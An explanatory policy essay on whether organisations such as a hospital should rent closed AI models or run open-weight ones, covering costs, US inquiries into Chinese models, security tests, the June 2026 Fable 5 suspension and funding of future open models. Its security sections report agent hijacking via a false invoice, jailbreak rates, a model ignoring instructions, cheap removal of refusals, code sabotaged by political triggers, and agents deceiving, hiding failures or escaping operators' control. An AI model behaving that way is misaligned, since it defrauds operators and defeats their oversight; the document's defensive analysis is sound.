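Until governments agree on shared tests, each organisation, such as a hospital, has to judge for itself whether an open-weight model is safe and useful enough to run. It also has to decide whether to rent a closed model, pay a host to run an open-weight one, or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

| | Closed service | Open-weight model on a host | Open-weight model on own machines |
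|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A fee per token, often the highest | A fee per token, often much lower | Hardware and staff, however little the hospital uses them |
| Privacy | The provider receives the data | The host receives the data, but a separate developer does not | The data can stay in the building |
| Control over changes | The provider can change or retire the model | The hospital can take its version to another host | The hospital decides |
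| Continuity | Depends on one provider | Another host can take over | Works offline, but the hospital must repair its own machines |
| Security work | Limiting and watching the agent | The same, plus checking and testing the model | All of that, plus protecting the servers |
| Legal exposure | The provider's terms; some providers cover copyright claims | The host's contract and the model's licence | The model's licence, usually with no warranty |

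A hospital that runs a model on its own machines protects its data only if those machines are secure. A clinic that accidentally leaves a server open to the internet could expose more data than a competent outside host would. The benefit also depends on the task. Glove orders contain no patient records, so the hospital gains little privacy by running its purchasing model itself. It would gain more by running a model that summarises doctors' notes.

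Owning the machines can also make a service less reliable. A single server that works 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. Two such servers that fail independently are both down for only about 53 minutes a year, but the hospital pays for twice the hardware. A host spreads the cost of spare machines over many customers. Closed providers do too, but they can withdraw the model, as Anthropic's customers found during the suspension of June 2026. A hospital that uses a host can protect itself against this by keeping a copy of its fine-tuned weights, if the host lets it export them.

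### When owning the machines pays

Suppose a service charges *a* dollars per million tokens. An organisation with its own machines pays a fixed monthly cost *F* for hardware and staff, plus a running cost *m* per million tokens. The two options cost the same at a volume of *V* million tokens a month, where *aV* = *F* + *mV*, so

*V* = *F*/(*a* − *m*).

With invented figures of *F* = $20,000, *a* = $4 and *m* = $0.50, the break-even volume is about 5.7 billion tokens a month. If one glove order takes 50,000 tokens, including stock checks and messages to the supplier, the hospital would have to place about 114,000 orders a month before its own machines saved money.

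The machines would then process about 2,200 tokens a second, day and night. If all the orders came during office hours, the rate would be about four times as high, so the hospital would need more hardware and *F* would rise.

The result also depends heavily on the price of the alternative.

| Price of the service per million tokens | Break-even volume per month |
|---|---|
| $4 | 5.7 billion tokens |
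| $2 | 13.3 billion tokens |
| $1 | 40 billion tokens |
| $0.50 or less | None: the service is always cheaper |

Current prices favour renting. A congressional investigation published in November 2026 found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers pay for access online, according to Uren (2026) in Lawfare. At that extreme, a Chinese model would cost about $0.13 per million tokens where an American one cost $4. The hospital would pay about $760 a month for 5.7 billion tokens at the Chinese price, compared with roughly $22,900 for the American service or for its own machines. Almost all of the saving comes from choosing a cheaper model, and the hospital would lose it by running that model on its own hardware. A service can charge less than the hospital's own running cost because it keeps its machines busy with many customers' requests. Uren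 notes that the investigators did not estimate the cost of self-hosting.

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per task, because a weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. By April 2026 the comparison had reversed, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than models of similar capability.

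Correcting a model's mistakes may cost more than running it. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.02 per order and gets 4% of orders wrong, while an expensive one costs $0.04 and gets 2% wrong. If correcting each mistake takes $5 of staff time, the average order costs $0.22 with the cheap model and $0.14 with the expensive one.

### Three American companies

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, with Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as case studies. They also asked whether American firms have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

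Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on the infrastructure of American service providers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that each day one model handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. If each of these took 2,000 tokens, Airbnb would use about 20 billion tokens a month, well above the break-even point for a $4 service. Even a company with that much usage may therefore prefer to use someone else's machines. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight models "full flexibility". It also says that most of its AI use relies on American models, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】華府擬強制美企披露中國AI使用情況，愛彼迎：僅少量採用中國模型* (2026).

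DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on computing and serving. Open weights make it easy to move a model to another host, but changing models is not always easy. Replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take DoorDash up to six months, although it could move most other uses almost immediately.

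Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. The company told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Geopolitical risk is a reason to worry about future rules or supply, and citing it doesn't imply that the company had found a fault in Kimi.

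The committees also used data from OpenRouter, where 60% of the tokens in American requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter has no data on models that companies run privately. But it also has no data on companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and developers who use a routing service may be unusually willing to try cheap models. The figure is good evidence of large demand, but it isn't an estimate of Chinese models' share of the American market.

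Better American models would give these companies more choice. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, drew a different conclusion from the popularity of open-weight models. In December, it cited lower AI costs as a benefit and said that organisations across industry sectors gain from these models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026). The three companies' accounts support the BSA on cost and customisation. However, its members have a commercial interest in cheap models to build products on, and lower costs do not resolve the committees' security concerns.

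### Security tests and suspicions

The committees established that companies use Chinese models widely, but offered much less evidence that these models endanger the companies that run them. Uren calls this part of their report "a bit handwavy". The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss some risks, which Uren thinks is probably true of any AI system. Neither Uren nor Bot Mutiny reports any finding that a Chinese model leaked data or sabotaged work at the three companies. The committees' report has a classified annex, so officials may know more, but the hospital can't read the annex or check any evidence in it.

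In their foreword, the chairmen cite break-ins at several South Korean banks in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are evidence of what criminals can do with such models, and a bank that had banned Chinese models from its own systems would have been just as exposed.

Another argument relies on Chinese law. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the law compels companies to give security authorities "technical support and assistance" on request. That is a strong reason not to send confidential data to a service in China, but a weaker objection to running a copy of the model on American servers, because the developer never receives the data. The authorities could have ordered the developer to plant a backdoor before release, but this is a suspicion unless someone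 finds one.

Tests of particular models give operators more information they can act on. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* summarises CAISI's 2025 results, including DeepSeek's weakness against hijacking and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). CAISI later tested GLM-5.2. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's results for the same model.

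| Model | Measured result | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's most secure model, 2025 | 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions in simulations | Operators whose agents read outside documents |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Answered 94% of malicious requests in jailbreaking tests, against 8% for American models | Operators who let the public use the model |
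| GLM-5.2 | Potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models tested | The same operators, though perhaps less than with other Chinese models |
| GLM-5.3 | Repeatedly reproduced code from memory after instructions not to | Operators who rely on written instructions to limit an agent |
| GLM-5.3 | Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests | People whom criminals might attack with it |

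Anthropic's result needs outside confirmation because the company competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The committees add that someone could cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to 3–6% for an estimated $4,400. This should be a greater worry for governments than for the hospital, which has no reason to remove the refusals from its own copy.

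The difference between DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 suggests that an operator should test the model it plans to use instead of judging it by its country of origin. The Straits Times also cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that these agents had escaped their operators' control, although some American companies' agents had.

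The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. The cause is unclear. A developer could have intended this, or training a model to follow political rules could have damaged its coding as a side effect. A software company should check the code whatever the cause.

### Rules that could change

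A model that works well can still become a legal problem. The chairmen recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they also want to stop organisations from using federal cybersecurity grants to buy such models. These are proposals, but an order made public in October already bars DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. The Treasury and the White House have also discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

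If the ban on contract work became law, a glove supplier that sold to veterans' hospitals might have to replace its model or lose those customers. If replacement took six months and the law allowed three, the supplier could be unable to sell to the hospitals for three months. The supplier might also break the law unknowingly, because a product it rents could contain a Chinese base model, as Composer 2 did.

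Licences can change too. The chairmen warn that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A new licence generally doesn't affect copies obtained under an older one, so the operator should save the original licence along with the weights.

### The operator's duties

An organisation that runs an open-weight model has to do work that the provider of a closed model would otherwise do. DoorDash told the committees that it treats "model inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted". It also checks model files against their hashes and accepts only secure file formats, since files in some formats can run hidden code when opened.

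A matching hash shows that the hospital has the file the developer published, but not that the file is safe. If the hospital downloads a derivative, it should also find out which base model it came from, because flaws in the base model can carry over. The committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. The hospital could already ask for one in its contracts.

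The hospital then needs to test its own version of the model, with its own instructions and tools. If the model passes all *n* independent tests, the hospital can be 95% confident that the model's true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 successful tests, the rate could still be 1%, or 100 mistakes in 10,000 invoices. The tests should resemble real work, and some should include attempts to deceive the model.

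The hospital should also examine how the model reached its answers. Irregular warned that tests that measure only success could miss rule-breaking like GLM-5.3's. For example, testers could tell a purchasing agent to obtain three quotations, make the third easy to invent, and check whether a supplier sent it.

Instructions in outside material are a particular danger. The false invoice that cost the clinics $400,000 was an example of what CAISI calls agent hijacking, which can also happen through websites and code repositories. The hospital can't assume that its model will resist every such instruction, so the payment system should enforce the limits. If it capped total payments to new accounts at $5,000 a day, when an agent could previously have sent $400,000, the largest one-day loss would fall by a factor of 80. That would more than make up for a model that is 12 times as easy to hijack,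 as long as staff noticed the fraud within a few days.

Someone also has to watch for faults after the agent starts work. If an update or a new kind of invoice raised the error rate to 5%, staff who checked 60 randomly chosen decisions a day would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one error on the first day. They would need authority to stop the agent. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but its staff let the test continue.

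The operator must decide whether to install updates. It should keep its fine-tuning data and tests so that it can adapt and check a new base model quickly, and keep the old version in case the new one performs worse. But the next version may not be available to download. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Users can keep earlier versions, but may have to switch developers to get a better open-weight model.

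The hospital's agent should treat messages from other parties' agents as untrusted, check which company each agent represents, and reveal no more than the deal requires. A person should confirm unusual or expensive offers through a contact the hospital already knows. The hospital also needs a way to trade without agents, because the other party may refuse to deal with them. United Airlines planned to block customers' AI agents in November 2026, citing cyber threats, according to a news brief beside *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

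### Who should run their own model

An organisation gains most from its own machines if it has a large, steady workload and already employs people who can run them. Others may have a good reason to pay more. A hospital might refuse to let patient records leave the building, or a ship might need a model that works without an internet connection. A small model for one narrow task can also be practical on a modest machine if someone maintains it.

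A small clinic with no technical staff could not manage its own open-weight model. A week has 168 hours, so continuous cover would take at least five people working 40 hours each. The clinic could avoid some of this by turning its agent off at night, but it would still need someone to test updates and respond to attacks. A closed service with strict payment limits is probably safer for the clinic than an open-weight model that nobody looks after.

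If twenty clinics shared one system that cost $20,000 a month, each would pay $1,000, and together they could hire specialists that none of them could afford alone. They would also all be exposed to the system's faults, so each clinic should keep its own payment limits and a way to order supplies by telephone.

The hospital buys too few gloves to justify running a purchasing model on its own machines. If it wants to fine-tune the model and keep the same version, it would do better to use a host, save a copy of the weights and, once a year, practise moving them to another host. If nobody on its staff can test the fine-tuned model, it should rent a finished service instead.

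## What states gain and risk, and who will keep supplying open models

A hospital that rents an AI service depends on the provider's government as well as on the provider. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models three days after their release.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was released only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users'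 nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order denied American allies an ability they could already get from a Chinese developer. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

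The order was an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce often uses such letters to control chip sales to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

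Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allowed the order. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, but someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model's weights. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. One company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

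On 26 June Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 release to vetted partners at the government's request.

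G7 leaders met in France the week after the order, while both models were still unavailable. President Macron called the American response "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI (Newsday, 2026). A European Commission spokesman said Europe should be able to "act on its own terms", and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, spoke of a "kill switch" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*).

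### What a state with its own copy would have had

A state that already held open weights could have kept using them throughout, because a letter to the developer doesn't stop a copy abroad from running. But it would not have had the best model available, because the order left Anthropic's older models and every other company's models running, and some were more capable than GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at the time. Most foreign users would have done better to switch to another closed model for 19 days. Open weights would have mattered much more if the order had covered every leading American model.

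A state can store the weights cheaply. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each and fit on one ordinary disk. Running the model takes much more hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a state would need 18 of them just to hold one working copy.

A government with many users needs far more. Suppose 500,000 civil servants each use 20,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, for a total of about 350,000 tokens a second. If each set of 18 chips handles 5,000 tokens a second, that requires about 70 sets, or 1,260 chips. At one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, they would use about 1.3 megawatts, which most countries can easily supply. Training a new model on 100,000 such chips would take 100 megawatts, so electricity is a bigger obstacle to training models than to running them.

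The state would also need people who could maintain and test the system, and they might prefer to work for an AI company. The state would have no right to the developer's next model. If the developer stopped publishing its models, the state's copy would keep working but fall further behind newer ones.

Chips are the hardest of these to replace. The United States and China control 90% of the world's computing power, according to Fortune's June report on the G7. The United States has also extended its controls on chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). A state that doesn't depend on American models can therefore still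 have trouble buying the chips to run its own.

### The United States

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan aimed to have allies build on American technology. The June order gave allies a reason not to, and most of the best models they could download instead were Chinese.

American officials have tried to limit the use of those models at home. In July the White House favoured bans on particular Chinese models over a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. By mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a combination of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for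 American open models.

A ban on one model would be hard to enforce because people can rename a derivative and its origin may stay hidden, as it did at first with Cursor's Composer 2, which was built on Kimi. Officials would also have to decide how much of a merged model must come from the banned model for the ban to apply.

The case for restrictions is stronger in government work. In June 2026 the contractor Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote less secure code when told the user worked for the US government, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. An agency has good reason to avoid such a model, even if nobody intended the flaw. The institute acknowledges that nobody has publicly shown a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model.

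Congress has considered helping American alternatives. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to find out what stops people from using American open models and to coordinate with the companies that make them. Commerce would also publish assessments comparing Chinese and other "foreign adversary" models with American ones on cost and performance. The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times called this a double standard in *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026).

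The Open-Source AI Leadership Act was introduced in the House on 27 August and passed a subcommittee on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). It then needed approval from the full Energy and Commerce Committee before it could reach the House floor. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session begins in January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced in a House with a Democratic majority.

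Even if it passed, the bill might not change much. American companies told Congress that they chose Chinese models for their price and flexibility, and better information won't make an American model cheaper or more capable. Evans's summary mentions no money for training models.

### China

China gains influence from open models, even though their developers earn nothing directly when a hospital downloads the weights and runs them itself. Programmers learn to work with Qwen and DeepSeek, write tools for them and build products on them. Licensing helps, since 81% of Chinese releases with more than 20 billion parameters have one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. The institute also cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models, even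 when CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China (2026). Three months later, on 16 October, his government's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or license. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that 23 of them concern AI. The thresholds for large models include 10²⁶ FLOP of training, two trillion parameters, and a world top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards.

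Kimi K3 would exceed the size threshold, but a small purchasing model would fall far below it. The ministries took public comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that registration covers licensing technology abroad, but that it is less clear what counts as exporting a model. The interim registration system did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

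China's draft would restrict model weights but exempt access through websites, apps and APIs, so foreigners could still rent the models. The United States, by contrast, restricted access in June to a model whose weights it had no reason to expect anyone to publish. If China's final rules keep the exemption and officials refuse licences for open releases, foreign users of the best Chinese models would become customers whom Beijing could later cut off.

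That would give China more control but reduce the influence it gained by giving models away. Foreign governments that worry about losing access to American models have little reason to accept the same risk from China, so Beijing has a reason to use the rules sparingly. But it also has to consider misuse, since criminals in China can download these models too, and it may not want to help foreign competitors that build on Chinese work.

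### States without a frontier developer

A state with no leading developer can adopt an open-weight model as it is, adapt one, or build its own.

| | Adopting | Adapting | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | India's plan, announced in January 2025, to host DeepSeek models on Indian servers | Singapore's SEA-LION, based on Qwen3 | South Korea's national model programme |
| What the state gains | Control over its data and a copy nobody can withdraw | The same, plus better results in local languages | Control over the training data and the timing of new versions |
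| What it still lacks | A say in how the model behaves | Control over what the base model learned | Usually chips, which it still has to import |
| Main cost | Machines and the staff to run them | Those, plus local data and fine-tuning | A full training run, repeated for each generation |

Adopting an existing open model unmodified is the fastest option, and India's plan to do so addressed an immediate worry about sending citizens' data to China. But the model may be poor at local languages and law.

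Singapore needed a model that worked well in Southeast Asian languages. The team behind its model, SEA-LION, built some earlier versions on American base models before moving to Qwen3, so adapting a model doesn't tie a state permanently to one supplier. The team can reuse its data and tests with a new base, but must repeat the fine-tuning. However, a legal restriction on the base model could affect everyone who uses the adapted version.

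South Korea removed Naver, one of its largest technology companies, from its national AI programme because Naver's model relied on components trained elsewhere, according to Mondaq. Barring such components makes models more independent but more expensive, because developers must recreate parts they could have downloaded for free. Mondaq adds that national AI projects still depend almost entirely on Nvidia hardware.

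For most small states, adapting an existing open model seems the best choice. It meets most local needs at a small fraction of the cost of building one, and a state that keeps its data, tests and several base models can switch suppliers. But this approach depends on someone continuing to publish good base models.

### Who pays for future base models

A few companies now pay to train open models, but Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, doubts that they will continue. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, he argues that the cost of training a relevant model is rising from millions of dollars to billions, and that a company can earn more by selling its best model than by giving it away. Meta has already shifted its attention away from Llama. Lambert thinks Chinese startups such as Moonshot and Z.ai will come under financial pressure first.

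Nvidia has more money and benefits when people buy chips to run open models. But Lambert thinks it might also stop releasing them, because its models could compete with its biggest customers, its profits could fall, or it could keep its chips for a closed model of its own. He concludes that as more companies come to rely on open-weight models, they will eventually have to share the cost. In return, they would get early access and a say in decisions such as the model's size.

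In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described growing pressure on Chinese developers from restrictions on chips and distillation. This supports Lambert's view that the current supply of open models is fragile, but not necessarily his solution.

Suppose 50 companies split the $2 billion cost of a base model, paying $40 million each, and the model saves each company $60 million. If the consortium publishes the weights, a member gains $20 million but a company that refuses to join gains the full $60 million, so each company would prefer the others to pay.

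A consortium could reduce this problem by collecting the pledges only if all 50 companies sign. Each signatory would then know that the model depended on its own contribution. The consortium could also give members the model some months before its public release, but early access would have to be worth more than $40 million to persuade a company that expected the project to go ahead anyway. A longer delay would benefit members more but make the release less useful to everyone else.

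Readers who commented on Lambert's post objected that members would keep their best work to themselves. An AI laboratory might contribute money and ordinary methods but save its most efficient training techniques for its own products, which would leave the shared model mediocre. This objection is serious for a consortium of rival AI developers, but weaker if most members are users, such as hospitals, banks and online shops, because they have few training secrets to withhold. They would keep their own data and fine-tuning, but that wouldn't make the base model worse. They would have to hire a strong central team, since a group of buyers can't train a model by committee. Lambert admits that he instinctively expects a consortium to fail.

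The Manhattan Institute would rely on American AI companies to supply open models instead. The companies want an exemption from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, a company that used the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had judged the risks.

This plan would need little public money, but its success would depend on how soon companies had to publish their models. The best open-weight models already lag closed ones by roughly six to eight months, so a closed model published after a year would usually be out of date. Publishing it after three months would help users more but cost the company more in lost sales, and companies might then decide that the antitrust exemption wasn't worth having. The Manhattan Institute accepts that only a narrow range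 of models may be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and harmless to their developers' business. The exemption could also make it easier for companies to coordinate on prices, so Congress would have to limit it to cooperation on security.

Public funding has already produced a large open model, BLOOM. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports that BLOOM was trained on a French public supercomputer and that more than 1,000 people from 250 organisations took part. The computing time was worth about €3 million. A $2 billion model would cost hundreds of times as much, and a state would have to pay again for the next one. Ten states could pay $200 million each, but they would have to agree on languages, content rules and who could see the model first. Governments have a better reason to pay than most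 companies, because they also value a supply that no foreign power can cut off.

### Training spread over many sites

Volunteers or small companies might also pool their computers to train a model, but slow connections between them make this difficult. During training, the chips have to combine their changes to the weights, which they do constantly over very fast connections inside a data centre. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one full set of changes takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and would take more than three hours to send over a 100-megabit internet connection.

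Developers get around this by letting each site train its own copy for many steps before it shares anything. The site then compresses and sends only the most important changes. Sending 1% of the data takes about two minutes. The software combines the changes from all the sites, and each site continues from the combined version.

In March 2026, the developers of Covenant-72B described it as the largest run of this kind, though a larger one may have followed. They trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the formula *C* ≈ 6*ND* gives about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a seventh of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and about 1/200 of the threshold in China's draft rules. Covenant-72B shows that the method works, but not that it can produce a model close to the frontier.

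Spreading the work also doesn't reduce the computing needed. Participants have to pay for their chips and electricity, so they need either a reward or a strong belief in the project. They may also try to cheat by submitting useless or harmful changes.

| Source of future models | Who bears the cost | Main incentive | Who holds control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, such as Nvidia | The company | Sales of its other products | The company, which can stop at any time |
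| Consortium | Its members, at $40 million each in the example | Early access and a say in the design, though a company can still benefit without joining | The members, probably led by the largest contributors |
| Antitrust trade | AI companies, through lost sales | Legal room to cooperate | The companies, within limits set by Congress and the evaluators |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Security of supply and local languages | The governments that pay |
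| Many sites | Everyone who supplies computing power | A reward or belief in the project | The organisers, who choose the data and design |

A consortium of users with help from governments looks like the most promising way to pay for a near-frontier model. Governments could cover part of the cost that each company would otherwise leave to the others, and neither group would depend on selling the model. A reckless release would also be less likely than with five rival developers, because the consortium's most optimistic member could not publish the weights alone.

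A training run spread over many sites would be harder to control. No government could stop it by sending a letter to one company, which would appeal to the Europeans who objected in June. But if the model turned out to be dangerous halfway through training, it might be hard to make every participant stop.

### If the large suppliers stopped

If Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Nvidia and the other large suppliers all stopped publishing weights, every existing copy would still run. If the best open model was six months behind closed models when publication stopped, it would be 18 months behind after one year and 30 months behind after two. How much the lag mattered would depend on the task.

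No one has measured how quickly open-weight models lose their value without successors, so the times in this table are rough guesses.

| Use | What would cause problems | How long existing models might remain good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech or sorting invoices | New file formats and unsupported software | Five years or more |
| Buying gloves through an agent | New protocols and new ways to hijack agents | Two to three years |
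| Writing software | New programming tools, and competitors with better models | About a year |
| Defending a network | Attackers with newer models | Some months |

An existing open model would stay useful longest for simple, stable tasks. If it can read this year's invoices, it can probably read next year's. It would become inadequate soonest where it has to be nearly as capable as an opponent. A bank's security team, for example, might have to return to closed models within a year, even if its own copy still worked as well as before.

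Without new releases, people would still fine-tune the old models and build better tools around them, which would slow the decline. They could also distil newer closed models if the providers failed to prevent it. But many developers might leave quickly, some of them for closed services, which would leave fewer people to maintain the software that runs open-weight models. Linåker and colleagues cite research showing that users on Hugging Face gather around a new model and soon move to the next one.

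A halt would help security in one way, because attackers would also stop getting better models to download. They would keep the models they already had, but defenders would have time to catch up.

A complete halt in open releases is unlikely. Lambert expects companies to keep publishing small models, which are cheap to make and don't compete with their best products, but expects fewer to publish models close to the frontier. The hospital could then still find a new model for purchasing every year or two. A government that wanted its own near-frontier model for cyber defence would be much worse off. It could store the last good weights, but the teams that knew how to train a successor would probably have moved to closed laboratories or other work, so restarting would be slow and expensive.
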